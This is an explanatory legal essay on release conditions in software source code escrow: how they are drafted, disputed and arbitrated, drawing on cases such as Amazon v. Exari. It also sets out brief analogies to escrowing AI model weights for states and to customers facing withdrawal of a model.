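# Release Conditions in Source Code Escrow: How They Are Defined, Whether Courts Enforce Them, and What They Teach About Escrowing AI Weights Between States

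## What is source code escrow, and what does a release condition do?

Source code escrow is an arrangement in which a software vendor (the licensor) leaves its product's source code with a third party (the escrow agent), who gives it to a customer (the licensee) if an agreed event occurs. The agent is usually a company that specialises in this work. The deposit also includes build instructions and documentation. A release condition is an event, defined in the contract, that entitles the licensee to the deposit. Most often it is the licensor's insolvency or a breakdown in its support. The practice began in the United States in the 1970s, according to Štorha (2020) in a master's thesis, *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution*. Clarke (1994), in *When Your Software Supplier Lets You Down*, dates the British service to 1983.

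### Source code and object code

Source code is the text programmers write in languages such as C or Java, which other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. To fix a fault or add a feature, somebody normally has to change the source code and compile it again. But the licensee usually receives only the object code, according to Out-Law, the guidance service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a finished meal and source code to its recipe. If the restaurant closes, a diner with the recipe can take it to another chef.

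A licensee can keep running its object code after the licensor has closed, but eventually a fault will surface, a new operating system will break the program, or the business will need a function that the program lacks. A competent programmer with the source code can deal with all of these, and can also search for malicious content or move the program to a different processor. Štorha calls such work extremely difficult with object code alone.

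In principle, people can decompile object code, turning it back into something readable. Clarke thought this feasible for a small and crucial program but hopeless for a commercial application of several hundred thousand lines, because the result lacks the comments and meaningful names that show what each part is for. Clarke was judging by the tools and labour costs of 1994, and the size at which decompiling becomes hopeless may well have changed since.

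If a software supplier fails and there is no escrow, the licensee may have to wait months or years while the receiver, who takes charge of the company's assets for its creditors, impounds the source code, if it can be found, and sells it to the highest bidder. The buyer may have no interest in the old customers. Clarke suspected, though he gives no figures, that suppliers far more often let customers down while still in business, by withdrawing a product, dropping support for a particular machine, or losing the few people who understood the code. In these cases, a maintenance contract gives the licensee a claim for damages, but damages leave the software unrepaired.

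### From deposit to release

An escrow normally involves two contracts. The licence, often with a support agreement attached, sets out what the licensor must do for the licensee. The escrow agreement sets out what the agent must do with the deposit.

One of the two should also give the licensee permission to use the source code after release, since holding a copy does not in itself give the licensee the right to modify it. In a passage from her 2018 licensing guide, reprinted by Contreras (2022) in *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, the lawyer Heather Meeker advises licensees to insist on a present grant, which is a licence that the licensor gives at signing but that the licensee can use only after release. If the licensor only promises to grant a licence later, the licensee may have to ask a court to order the licensor to grant it, which courts are reluctant to do.

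A standard form by Iron Mountain, a US escrow agent, shows the remaining steps in detail. The form is in the papers of Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018), which was reviewing a contract for video-gaming software.

- **Deposit.** The licensor sends the material with a written description. The agent checks one against the other by eye and reports any mismatch to the licensor. Tests of whether the code is complete or will compile cost extra.
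- **Updates.** The licensor must send new versions as the main contract requires. The agent has no duty to chase them unless someone pays for a tracking service, priced in this form at $450 a year. A licensee that neglects this may find an old version in the vault.
- **Request.** When the licensee believes that a release condition has occurred, it asks the agent for the deposit. The agent has five business days to notify the licensor.
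- **Objection.** The licensor then has 20 business days to send a contrary instruction, a written statement that the condition has not occurred or that the licensor has cured it. If one arrives, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree, the licensor withdraws its objection, or an arbitrator or court settles the matter.
- **Release and permitted use.** If the licensor stays silent, the agent may release the deposit. The licensee must keep it confidential and may use it only to go on enjoying the benefits of the main contract.

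An undisputed release under these terms can therefore take about five weeks. The account costs $2,575 to set up and $2,000 a year to keep, counting the charge for one licensee. Meeker observes that the licensee typically pays, because a licensor close to bankruptcy may not pay the bill and the agent may refuse to release anything while fees are owed. Iron Mountain's form entitles the agent to collect its undisputed fees before releasing the deposit.

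When the release condition is met, the licensee gains a claim to the deposit, and its permission to use the deposit takes effect. Until then, the condition protects the licensor, since the agent may not hand over the code merely because the licensee is unhappy or would find it convenient.

Source code escrow differs from the older kind of escrow used for money or title deeds. In the older kind, Štorha explains, the depositor gives up control of the deposit, and neither side can touch it until the condition is fulfilled. A software licensor keeps its copyright and trade secrets throughout, and it can usually hold up a release by objecting. Under the Iron Mountain form, the licensor's silence is enough to allow a release, so Štorha's description of the standard agreements as requiring the licensor's explicit permission is too strong for that form.

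### Three-party and two-party agreements

The licensor, the licensee and the agent all sign a three-party agreement, so the licensee can negotiate the release conditions and enforce them in its own name. Štorha considers this form best for expensive, custom-built software that the licensee could not easily replace.

A licensor with hundreds of licensees for the same product usually prefers a two-party agreement. It signs once with the agent, makes one deposit, and periodically updates a list of the licensees who may claim against the deposit. *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment*, from the British Society for Computers and Law (SCL), describes a common variant in which licensees add themselves to the agreement.

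A listed licensee may become a party to a "two-party" escrow agreement, despite its name. Under Escrow London's *Two Party Multi Beneficiary Escrow Agreement*, which uses a register of licensees, each licensee joins the agreement when it receives confirmation that the agent has registered it. To claim the deposit, a licensee must have one of its officers swear a statutory declaration setting out the facts, with the supporting documents attached. The licensor has 28 days to answer.

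The licensor can remove any licensee from the register at any time and for any reason, on 30 days' notice. The licensee then loses its escrow protection, so it is exposed unless its own licence obliges the licensor to keep it registered. The agent must also remove a licensee when the licensor reports that the licensee has not paid its annual escrow charge. The two-party form is cheaper to set up and needs almost no negotiation, but a licensee that depends heavily on the software should read the removal clause before relying on the escrow.

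### What each side wants

The licensee's first interest is continuity. If the licensor can no longer maintain the software, the licensee wants to do the work itself or hire someone who can. Raymond, who once worked for an escrow company, adds leverage as a second motive. A licensee dissatisfied with slow or poor support is in a stronger bargaining position if it can credibly ask for the source code.

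Licensors want to keep their source code secret because secrecy protects the design and, as Raymond points out, is cheaper and more effective than policing the market and suing infringers. It also keeps customers coming back for maintenance and upgrades, which, according to Out-Law, often earn the licensor more than the original licence. A release puts both the design and this income at risk. A licensee, or one of its contractors, could copy the code into a rival product and save most of the cost of developing one. Even if no release happens, the possibility of one can put pressure on the licensor in an ordinary dispute about whether it fixed a bug quickly enough.

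This is why the parties bargain hard over release conditions. A broad condition, such as any breach of the support terms, protects the licensee if the licensor collapses, but it also gives the licensee leverage in small disputes. A narrow one, such as the complete end of the licensor's business, keeps the code safe but leaves the licensee unprotected if the licensor stays in business and neglects the software.

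Whether software goes into escrow depends a good deal on bargaining power. Out-Law gives the example of Microsoft, which would not put its off-the-shelf products into escrow for millions of users. A small developer selling to a large company may have to accept escrow or lose the sale. Some licensors also see advantages in escrow. A dated deposit can serve as evidence of authorship, and *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow*, a page by EscrowTech, which sells escrow services, recommends using an existing escrow as a selling point with customers.

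It is less clear how common escrow still is. Meeker wrote in 2018 that it had become much rarer. She attributed this to easier substitution between products, engineers' doubts that deposits were useful, and the rise of cloud services, which are very hard to capture in a deposit. But *NCC announces Sale of Escode Business* reported 13 consecutive quarters of revenue growth up to September 2025 at Escode, NCC Group's escrow subsidiary, and NCC Group (2026) reports that it completed the sale of Escode to funds managed by TDR Capital in May 2026. Both accounts could be right, since one firm's revenue can grow while a smaller share of licences includes an escrow clause.

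### The vocabulary of bankruptcy

Licensees often want escrow because they fear the licensor's bankruptcy, which is also when escrow faces the most legal problems. Contreras describes the two main US bankruptcy proceedings for companies. In Chapter 7, the company stops operating and a trustee, who manages its property, sells its assets to pay creditors. In Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts under a plan that the creditors and the court must approve. The company itself usually manages its property in Chapter 11, as "debtor in possession", with much the same powers as a trustee.

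When a company files a bankruptcy petition, all its legal and equitable interests at that moment pass into the estate, including copyrights, trade secrets and rights under contracts. Filing also starts the automatic stay. The U.S. Courts glossary entry *Automatic stay* describes this as an injunction that stops lawsuits, foreclosures and most collection activity against the company and the estate's property. The statute forbids "any act to obtain possession of property of the estate", so a licensee that wants the deposit at this point has to consider whether the deposit belongs to the estate, even though the escrow agent holds it.

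The trustee must also decide what to do with unfinished contracts, which lawyers call "executory". The term has no precise definition, according to a 1977 congressional report quoted in the Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 59*. In the 1985 *Lubrizol* case, a federal appeals court treated a contract as executory if both sides still had so much to do that either side's failure to finish would excuse the other from performing. Software licences often meet this test because the licensor still owes support or indemnities and the licensee still owes royalties or confidentiality.

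Assumption means the trustee keeps such a contract and performs it. Rejection means the trustee stops performing, which leaves the other party with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. In a 2019 ruling, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*, the Supreme Court held that rejection has the same effect as an ordinary breach and does not revoke rights the contract had already granted. Software licensees have more specific protection under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress added in 1988 so that they could keep their licences after rejection. Keeping the licence does not restore the licensor's support, though, and without that support the licensee needs the source code more than before.

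### Model weights and dependent states

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them, with suitable code and hardware, can run it. A licensee with object code can usually keep using the software after its supplier fails, until something breaks. A state whose hospitals or tax offices rely on a foreign model may be worse off. If its users reach the model over a network, they have no copy and would lose the use of it at once in a cutoff, when the supplier or its government withdraws access. The state might therefore want a third party to hold the weights and release them if a cutoff occurred.

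Lawyers wrote these contracts for companies, so applying them to states is reasoning by analogy. Under the Iron Mountain form in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget papers, if a new law makes the agent's task unlawful, the agent's obligations lapse until the law permits it again. Most software licensees can treat that as a remote possibility, but a state that fears a cutoff by a foreign government has to expect that the same government might also forbid the release.

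## Which events trigger release, and how precisely are they defined?

Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021) gives three "standard" release conditions: breach of the licence agreement, failure to operate as a going concern, and bankruptcy, whether the licensor or its creditors start it. Escode says that almost all the agreements that go to legal review come with changes to the release conditions.

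Licensors typically try to limit release to cases where they go bankrupt or out of business, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014), while licensees may also want release if the licensor fails to provide support. Parties seldom bargain hard over the rest of the escrow agreement, according to Meeker (reprinted in Contreras).

### Insolvency and bankruptcy filings

Meeker reports that nearly every agreement includes a Chapter 7 filing as a release condition and that licensors seldom object. A company in Chapter 7 is closing, so it has no support business left to protect. Chapter 11 is more disputed, because the licensor can argue that it will probably keep maintaining the software while it reorganises. A clause that refers only to "bankruptcy" covers both, so parties who want to treat them differently must name the chapter.

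Some licensors would be happy with bankruptcy as the only release condition. Raymond suggests this may be because a licensor in liquidation cares less about secrecy. He also suggests that a licensor hoping to reorganise may expect to defeat the condition in court, since US bankruptcy law restricts contract terms triggered by a bankruptcy filing.

In 1992 a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) published model provisions for software licences, including an escrow agreement. *Software Licensing* (2001), an outline for lawyers, credits the model licence to D. C. Toedt III, working with the ABA's Computer Programs Committee. It was a working draft that the ABA never endorsed, and Raymond found no later version. Under the two conditions that Raymond quotes, the licensee receives the deposit permanently if:

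- the licensor becomes insolvent, admits that it is insolvent, or admits a general inability to pay its debts as they fall due; or
- the licensor files a bankruptcy petition, or someone else files one against it and 60 days pass without a dismissal.

The 60 days protect the licensor against a creditor's petition that turns out to be unfounded. Law Insider's *Common use of Release Conditions Clause in Contracts*, which collects wording from real agreements, has a clause from six contracts that allows only 14 days. Suppose a creditor in a billing dispute files a petition on 1 March and the court dismisses it on 10 April. Under the 14-day clause, the licensee could have asked for the source code from the middle of March, although the licensor was never properly in bankruptcy. Under the ABA wording, the licensee would have had to wait until 30 April, after the dismissal. But if the petition is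 sound, the longer period makes the licensee wait two months for the code, even if the licensor may have stopped responding.

Overly and Karlyn's *Source Code Escrow Agreements* includes bankruptcy proceedings that "remain undismissed" in its checklist of release conditions. The checklist doesn't say for how many days, so a drafter who borrows the phrase has to add the number.

Contreras gives "insolvent" two meanings. A company is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A young software company that has borrowed heavily may be insolvent in the first sense while still paying its bills and fixing bugs. Its licensees could then claim the source code under a literal reading of the ABA model, but they would struggle to prove insolvency because they do not see the licensor's accounts. An admission of insolvency is easier to prove, but a licensor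 has good reason not to make one.

Financial conditions can also be met too late, since a company may lose its engineers months before it files for bankruptcy. In 1988 the lawyers Cary Sherman and Jonathan Berck, whom Raymond quotes, advised drafters to replace bankruptcy as a release condition with the loss of maintenance, which is what the licensee fears. They wanted a way around the bankruptcy rules, but I think the advice also holds for solvent licensors.

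### Ceasing business

Meeker's sample clause, which she drafted to favour the licensor, allows release "only if and when Licensor ceases business in the ordinary course". VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, also lists ceasing business operations as an example of a condition for automatic release. Licensors rarely have much reason to resist this condition. Unlike a bankruptcy condition, it protects the licensee when a licensor shuts down without filing a bankruptcy petition.

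It is less clear when a business has ceased. A licensor might dismiss its programmers and stop selling, but keep two employees to collect licence fees. It could argue that collecting fees is ordinary business. Escode's phrase "going concern" is no more precise. Accountants use it for a business they expect to keep operating, and an auditor's doubts about this do not establish that the business has already failed.

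A more serious weakness is that the condition is met only when the whole company ceases business. A licensor that sells payroll, stock control and accounting software could retire the payroll product, move its engineers to the other two and have its most profitable year. The company would not have ceased business on any reading, but a hospital that runs its payroll on the retired product would be no better off than if the licensor had closed. If Clarke was right to suspect that suppliers let customers down more often while still trading, licensees should worry about this gap most.

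### Ended and neglected support

Some drafters therefore list the end of support as a separate release condition. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* (2004) distinguishes a licensor that discontinues support from one that goes out of business and from one that breaches its maintenance obligations. Vaquill AI's *Source Code Escrow*, a vendor's guide, lists "discontinuing the product" as a release condition.

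A release condition based on breach might not cover an announced end of support. If the support contract runs for a year at a time, a licensor that declines to renew it has not breached it. The ABA model has a similar problem, because its release conditions count only if they occur during the "Maintenance Period". If the licensor can end that period by declining to renew, it can also end the licensee's escrow protection.

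Overly broad release conditions create trouble for the licensor. *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a 2023 practice note by Baldia, describes abandonment as occurring when a licensor "discontinues any sales, licenses or support of the software product". Read literally, this covers a licensor that stops selling to new customers but still supports existing ones. It may also cover one that drops an old version and offers everyone a free upgrade. A fairer condition would apply when the licensor stops supporting the version the licensee uses and offers no supported replacement on the same terms.

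Neglect is harder to prove than an announcement, which at least gives the licensee a dated document. The licensor still charges for support and opens a ticket for every complaint, but nobody repairs the software. Baldia lists a condition meant to catch this early, which applies if the licensor lays off a significant portion of the staff who develop or support the product. But the condition sets no number for "significant", the licensee cannot see the payroll records, and "lays off" does not cover engineers who resign or are reassigned to another product.

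Raymond mentions a still broader condition, which is met when the licensee alone decides that there is a reasonable threat to its use of the software. This would almost always protect the licensee, but it would leave the licensor with almost no protection for its code, and I expect few licensors would sign it.

The remaining trigger is breach of the maintenance duties themselves. According to Meeker, licensors are wary of this condition, particularly when the duties are vague or stringent. A licensor cannot tell when it has breached a vague duty, and it will quite often breach a stringent one, such as a promise to repair every fault within four hours. Baldia advises licensors to accept release only for "material" breaches that affect the licensee's ability to use the software, and to insist on a cure period, usually 30 days. The materiality requirement excludes trivial failures, but someone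 still has to judge which breaches are material.

A licensor can fail to provide needed support even when the software has no defect. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer that depends on the software to comply with changing laws. A payroll program that runs without errors may still be useless if it has last year's tax rates. A licensee in that position can ask for a separate release condition that applies if the licensor does not deliver the legal update by a set date and does not cure the failure.

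### Rewriting a vague support clause

Consider a clause that entitles the licensee to the deposit "if the licensor fails to provide adequate support". The parties may agree on it easily because each can imagine its own meaning of "adequate". A more precise version for the hospital's payroll software might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

1. A critical fault is one that stops a payroll run or makes the software pay wrong amounts, and for which the licensor has supplied no workaround.
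2. The licensor will have an engineer working on a critical fault within 8 hours of the licensee's report, and will deliver a correction or workaround within 7 days of the report.
3. If the licensor misses either deadline, the licensee may send it a written notice that identifies the fault.
4. If the critical fault remains 14 days after the licensor receives the notice, a release condition has occurred.
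5. A release condition also occurs if the licensor stops supporting the licensee's version and offers no supported replacement on the same terms.

Now suppose that the licensor quietly abandons the product but never announces it.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | "Adequate support" clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The licensor moves its payroll engineers to another product | Perhaps a failure, but the licensee does not know | No release condition yet |
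| 1 March, 09:00 | A payroll run fails and the hospital reports it; the helpdesk sends an automatic reply | Unclear | The 8-hour and 7-day periods begin |
| 1 March, 17:00 | No engineer has started work | Unclear | The licensor has missed the response deadline |
| 8 March, 09:00 | No correction or workaround has arrived | The hospital calls the support inadequate; the licensor points to its open ticket and a repair planned for summer | The licensor has missed the repair deadline |
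| 9 March | The licensor receives the hospital's notice | Still in dispute | The 14-day cure period begins |
| 23 March | The fault remains | Still in dispute | The release condition occurs at the end of the day |

The hospital can prove its case under the rewritten clause with the fault report, the log of the failed run and the dated notice. Under the original, an arbitrator would have to decide what level of support is adequate for payroll software, probably after hearing experts from both sides. A clause that allowed release only when the licensor ceased business would not apply, because the licensor is still selling its other two products.

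The rewritten clause also protects the licensor. If the licensor delivers a working correction on 20 March, the source code stays in escrow, even though the hospital has gone 19 days without a working payroll system. If no correction comes, the hospital can request the deposit starting on 24 March, but on Iron Mountain's timetable an unopposed release would come in late April. The hospital would then have to find programmers who could understand the code. Escrow on these terms is a remedy for abandonment but is of little use in an outage, so the hospital needs some other way to pay its staff in March.

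The parties can still dispute a precisely drafted condition. The licensor may say that the fault lies in another company's database, or that the hospital caused it by changing a setting. The licensor could also repair each fault on the thirteenth day of the cure period and never have to release the code. A licensee can guard against this by adding a condition based on repeated missed deadlines, such as three critical faults in a year that each took more than 7 days to repair, even if the licensor eventually cured them. Licensors will resist, since one bad month could then trigger release.

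The licensee must also check that the escrow agreement contains the same conditions as the licence. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) warns that a licensor with a "master" escrow agreement for many customers may already have defined the conditions differently in that agreement. If the escrow agreement covers only bankruptcy, a clause negotiated in the licence to release the code when support fails may be of little use.

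### Sale of the product or the company

A licensor may sell the software to a company that has not signed the escrow agreement. Unless the new owner takes over the licensor's duties, there may be no one obliged to deposit new versions, and the code the agent holds will slowly become useless.

Baldia's wording for this condition requires that the licensor transfer its rights in the deposit and that the transfer prevent it from performing its obligations. A licensee could find the second requirement hard to prove. The licensor might say it can still perform by hiring the buyer as a subcontractor, or the buyer might provide support for a few months and then stop.

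It would be simpler to make release depend on whether the new owner signs the escrow agreement within, say, 30 days of the sale, because it is easy to check whether a signed document exists. A licensor may still object that the condition gives a potential buyer one more thing to worry about, but the buyer can easily satisfy it by signing. But in a bankruptcy sale, the trustee may dispute any condition that depends on a transfer of the contract.

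Change of control is a much harder condition to negotiate. The licensor still owns the software, but somebody else acquires the licensor. Baldia gives the example of a sale of all or substantially all of the licensor's stock or assets. Meeker calls the condition a "poison pill", meaning a term that makes a company unattractive to buy. A buyer of a software company with 200 licensees does not want all 200 to become entitled to the source code when the deal closes.

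The condition is also a poor guide to whether support will suffer. The buyer may be a larger company with more engineers and may give the licensee better service than before. Conversely, a licensor could sell only the payroll product, perhaps a tenth of its business, without any change in control of the company. A licensee that fears a particular competitor can name it in the clause. Otherwise, it would probably do better to bargain for a strong support condition that binds whoever owns the software.

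### Withdrawal of an AI model

Escode notes that the risks in these relationships change as developers find new ways to deploy their products. AI models that customers use over a network are one example. AI companies regularly retire older models while the rest of the business grows, so release conditions tied to bankruptcy or ceasing business do little for a customer that depends on one model.

The nearest condition in ordinary software escrow is product discontinuation, which appears on Vaquill AI's list. The list is evidence of what one vendor recommends, not of what AI companies accept. To apply this condition to a model, the parties must decide what counts as the product. If the licensor replaces a model with a newer one under the same name, it can say that it has discontinued nothing, even though the customer's system may now behave differently. If the contract names an exact version,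 every routine retirement would trigger release, and the licensor would have to hand over weights that may still be valuable to competitors.

One possible compromise would guarantee the named version until an agreed date. The release condition would be met only if the licensor withdrew that version before then and offered no successor that passed tests agreed at signing. The tests would serve the same purpose as the fault definition in the payroll clause. This compromise is extrapolated from software contracts, and an AI company might well refuse it.

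### Domain registries and thresholds in hours

Escrow agreements for internet domain data define their conditions much more exactly. ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, contracts with a registry operator for each generic top-level domain, such as .shop. The operator must leave its registration data with an escrow agent so that someone else can take over if the operator fails. Under ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), which its board approved on 12 March 2026, the operator makes a full deposit every Sunday and at least an update each day from Monday to Saturday. The agent has 24 hours to check each deposit.

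If a registry function reaches an emergency threshold, ICANN may appoint a temporary operator. The 2026 agreement keeps the thresholds in its performance specification. Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* reproduces these figures from an earlier version:

| Function | Total downtime in a week |
|---|---|
| DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses | 4 hours |
| DNSSEC, which lets computers check that those answers are genuine | 4 hours |
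| EPP, through which domain sellers register and change names | 24 hours |
| Public look-up of registration data | 24 hours |

These are weekly totals, so four separate one-hour failures of the domain name service would be enough. Nobody has to decide whether the operator's support was "adequate" or its breach "material".

Release for missed deposits also depends on a numerical test. Under the wording that the 2026 agreement replaced, one route to release required ICANN to wait five days after a deposit was due, send a notice, and then wait another seven days. Now ICANN can call for the data if the operator makes no valid full deposit for eight consecutive days starting on a Sunday. For example, it could do so if the operator submitted nothing valid from Sunday 7 March to Sunday 14 March 2027. The new test has no separate notice or cure period, but the eight days include a second Sunday,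 which gives the operator another chance.

Software licensees could borrow the method, but probably not the numbers. All registries perform much the same functions, and outsiders can test remotely whether those functions work. A simple uptime test would not detect a payroll program that runs but calculates the wrong tax. Release also does less harm to a registry operator than to a software licensor. ICANN receives a licence to use the data to run or transfer the domain, and an operator that shows it can resume service may take the registry back. A software licensor cannot make its source code secret again after a licensee has read it.

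Even ICANN's list includes conditions that are not numerical, such as the operator having "ceased to conduct its business in the ordinary course" or become insolvent. These carry the same uncertainties as in a software contract. But the agent must make the data available within 24 hours of a written notice from ICANN stating that one of the conditions has occurred, and under the release terms the operator has no equivalent of the contrary instruction used in software escrow.

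## Who decides that a release condition has been met?

In most software escrows, nobody decides whether the release condition has been met unless the licensor objects. If the licensor stays silent, the agent releases the deposit without checking. If the licensor objects by sending a contrary instruction, the agent holds the deposit until the two sides settle or a court or arbitrator decides. Under the alternative, demand release, the agent hands over the deposit when the licensee requests it, and the licensor has to dispute the release afterwards.

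### Contrary instructions

A contrary instruction is easy to give. Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* collects clauses used by Data Securities International (DSI), a US escrow agent, that don't require the licensor to give reasons or evidence. The licensor has 10, 15 or 20 business days to send the instruction, depending on the contract. SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), another American form, allows 30 days.

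Some contracts require more of the licensee. One clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Software Source Code Clause in Contracts* requires the licensee's notice to specify the nature and circumstances of the event that entitles it to the code. A licensee could reasonably ask for similar detail in return, such as a statement signed by one of the licensor's officers that answers each alleged failure. One DSI contract collected by Law Insider requires the licensor's objection to be signed and on company letterhead, but that only guards against forgery and doesn't prevent the licensor from making a false objection.

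Once the licensor has objected, which takes only a letter, the licensee has to start the proceedings and pay for them. It must also prove failures that happened inside the licensor's business, while still running software that nobody is repairing.

### Demand release

Under demand release, the licensee instead gets the code within days, and the licensor has to bring the case. If the licensor wins, the tribunal can order the licensee to destroy its copies and pay damages, but the licensee's programmers may already have read the code. Mistakes then hurt licensors whose code went to someone with no right to it, while under the usual procedure they mostly hurt licensees who had to wait for code they were entitled to.

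Demand guarantees work similarly. The bank pays when it receives the documents named in the guarantee, and the parties argue about the underlying contract later. ICANN's registry escrow is also similar, since the operator cannot delay a release by objecting.

SourceFile's form has no such option. Baldia suggests something like it for software, advising licensees to identify situations where they may need immediate access, such as the licensor acting in bad faith or filing for bankruptcy. Bad faith is a poor trigger because somebody would first have to determine that it existed. A bankruptcy filing is easy to check, but bankruptcy law may block a release that depends on it. The best triggers are probably events that a document can prove, such as the licensor's announcement that it will end support. The agent could then compare the document with a description in the contract, much as a bank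 does.

### Why agents avoid judging the facts

One release condition in SourceFile's form is any event showing "with reasonable certainty" that the licensor cannot or will not meet its obligations, including the correction of defects. To apply that test, an agent would have to examine the faults and hear from engineers on both sides. The release procedure avoids this by having the agent count 30 days, which takes no judgement. Iron Mountain's *Three-Party Escrow Service Agreement* (2005) states that the agent need not "inquire into the truth or evaluate the merit" of any statement in a notice.

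Agents also charge far too little to insure either side against a wrong decision. The 2005 agreement limits each party's liability to one year of escrow fees, with exceptions that include theft, proven gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Iron Mountain's later Louisiana form sets the fee at $2,000 a year, so under a similar cap a licensor could recover about $2,000 for the loss of what may be its most valuable trade secret.

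SourceFile instead protects itself by excluding lost profits and other consequential damages, and by barring claims brought more than a year after the event. The licensor and licensee must also indemnify it "jointly and severally", except for actual fraud or wilful or reckless misconduct. SourceFile can therefore recover the whole amount from either of them, so a licensee whose licensor is insolvent may end up paying for both. The indemnity in Data Securities International's *Source Code Escrow Agreement* (1999) is a little narrower, because it applies only if the agent has acted in a reasonable and prudent manner.

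Suppose a licensor has dismissed all its engineers but writes to the agent that support is continuing as normal. Even if the agent suspects that this is untrue, its neutrality requires it to hold the deposit. Releasing it would breach the escrow agreement, and the agent might lose its indemnity.

An agent that wants to stay out of a dispute between the parties can sometimes file an interpleader action, which asks a court to decide who is entitled to the deposit. SourceFile may do this whenever it receives a contrary instruction. Iron Mountain's 2005 agreement allows it only if the licensor or licensee refuses to arbitrate. Interpleader frees the agent from the dispute, but the licensee still has to prove its case. It can also undermine an arbitration clause. SourceFile, for example, keeps its right to go to court even if the parties have chosen arbitration.

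### Arbitration and competing forums

Escrow agents usually prefer alternatives to court such as binding arbitration, according to Baldia. Under Iron Mountain's 2005 agreement, a single arbitrator chosen by the New York office of the American Arbitration Association decides disputes. SourceFile's form makes arbitration optional, and parties who choose it give up their rights to a jury and an appeal. Having no appeal helps a licensee who needs the code quickly, but neither arbitration clause sets a deadline for the award.

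The AAA's commercial rules include an expedited procedure for small claims, which parties can also adopt for larger ones. A claim for source code has no obvious dollar value, so the contract should adopt the procedure expressly. It could also name the arbitrator in advance, limit the hearing to whether the release condition has occurred, and require a decision within, say, 60 days. The parties could argue about damages later. Sixty days is tight for a dispute about software quality, but much more realistic if the condition depends on dated notices and missed deadlines.

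Fast arbitration is of little use if the arbitrator has to wait for a court, as happened to Amazon in 2015 in a dispute with Exari, its supplier of contract-assembly software. Their licence gave the courts of King County, Washington, exclusive jurisdiction, while the escrow agreement required arbitration in Boston. Both documents contained the same release condition, an uncured breach of a "substantial, material obligation" under the licence.

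Exari terminated the contract and stopped providing services on 5 February. Amazon gave notice the next day that it would seek the source code. Exari sued in Seattle on 9 March, and Amazon filed for arbitration two days later. Each then asked the judge to halt the other's claim.

On 9 July, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington sided with Exari in its *Order on Cross-Motions to Stay and/or Dismiss and/or Compel Arbitration*. The judge reasoned that whether Exari had breached the licence was a dispute under the licence, so it belonged in court. The arbitration clause also covered disputes over "the rights or obligations of any Party", but she refused to apply this to every contract between the two companies, because the escrow agreement would then "swallow" the licence. Any arbitration had to wait for the court's decision. She also paused Amazon's request for a declaration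 that it was entitled to the code. The order came 153 days after Amazon's notice, and no one had yet ruled on who was at fault.

Štorha treats the case as a warning that an arbitration clause may give the licensee little reassurance, because the disputed duties are often in the licence or maintenance contract. But the order is one trial judge's reading of particular wording, and drafters can avoid the problem. Both contracts could state that the escrow arbitrator decides whether a release condition has occurred, including whether any necessary breach of the licence took place, and that this finding binds the parties only on the question of release. A court considering damages might later disagree about the breach, but the licensee would have learned much sooner whether it could have the code.

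### The two procedures in days

The timeline below uses SourceFile's 30-day objection period and its rule that the agent releases the deposit five business days after receiving an award. SourceFile's form has no cure period, so the example borrows the two in the Exari licence. The breach had to last more than 30 days, and then continue for another 30 days after Amazon gave notice that it intended to invoke the release clause. (Amazon might have argued that the two periods could overlap, but the timeline runs them one after the other.)

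It also assumes that the licensee never delays, that notices arrive immediately, that the agent acts on the request the day after receiving it, and that the parties have added a 60-day limit on arbitration.

| Day | With contrary instructions | With demand release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The licensor breaches its support duties | Same |
| 31 | The licensee gives notice that it will invoke the release clause | Same |
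| 62 | The second cure period is over; the licensee requests the deposit | Same |
| 63 | The agent forwards the request to the licensor | The agent releases the deposit |
| 64 | The agent waits | The licensor starts arbitration |
| 93 | The licensor sends a contrary instruction on the last permitted day | The licensee has had the code for 30 days |
| 94 | The licensee starts arbitration | The arbitration continues |
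| 124 | The arbitration continues | The arbitrator rules; if the licensor wins, the licensee must give up the code |
| 154 | The arbitrator rules for the licensee | |
| 161 | The agent releases the deposit | |

If the licensor had not objected, the agent would have released the code on day 94, 31 days later than under demand release. Its objection increases the difference to 98 days. If the arbitration took a year instead of 60 days, the agent would release the code on day 466, and the difference would be 403 days.

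Demand release does not shorten the first 62 days, because the cure periods are part of the release condition. A licensee that cannot go two months without support must also negotiate shorter cure periods.

The objection period can also work as a third cure period. SourceFile lets the licensor object that it has cured the failure, even if the cure came after the licensee's request. The licensor could ignore a fault for three months, deliver a patch on day 93 and prevent the release. If the patch only partly works, the arbitrator has to decide whether it counts as a cure. If the next fault counts as a new breach, the licensee starts again from day 0. A release condition based on repeated failures would close this gap, as would a rule that a cure counts only if it is completed before the licensee's request.

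### The longest delay

SourceFile's form sets no limit on how long a licensor acting in bad faith could delay release. The licensor can use all 30 days to object, and the agent then holds the deposit until the dispute ends, unless both sides instruct it otherwise. A court case, including appeals, could take years. The agent will act on any court "order or judgment", which could include an order for interim delivery, but in arbitration it will act only on the arbitrator's "final decision". Parties who choose arbitration should therefore provide for interim awards, or keep the right to ask a court for an injunction when the software needs critical maintenance, as Baldia recommends.

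A long enough delay could end the licensee's claim. After an initial three years, SourceFile's agreement renews annually, and the licensor can stop the renewal with 45 days' notice. The agent must then return the deposit to the licensor. Holding the deposit during a dispute is not listed among the duties that survive termination. A licensee could still argue, against the contract's wording, that the duty to hold the deposit until a ruling should prevail.

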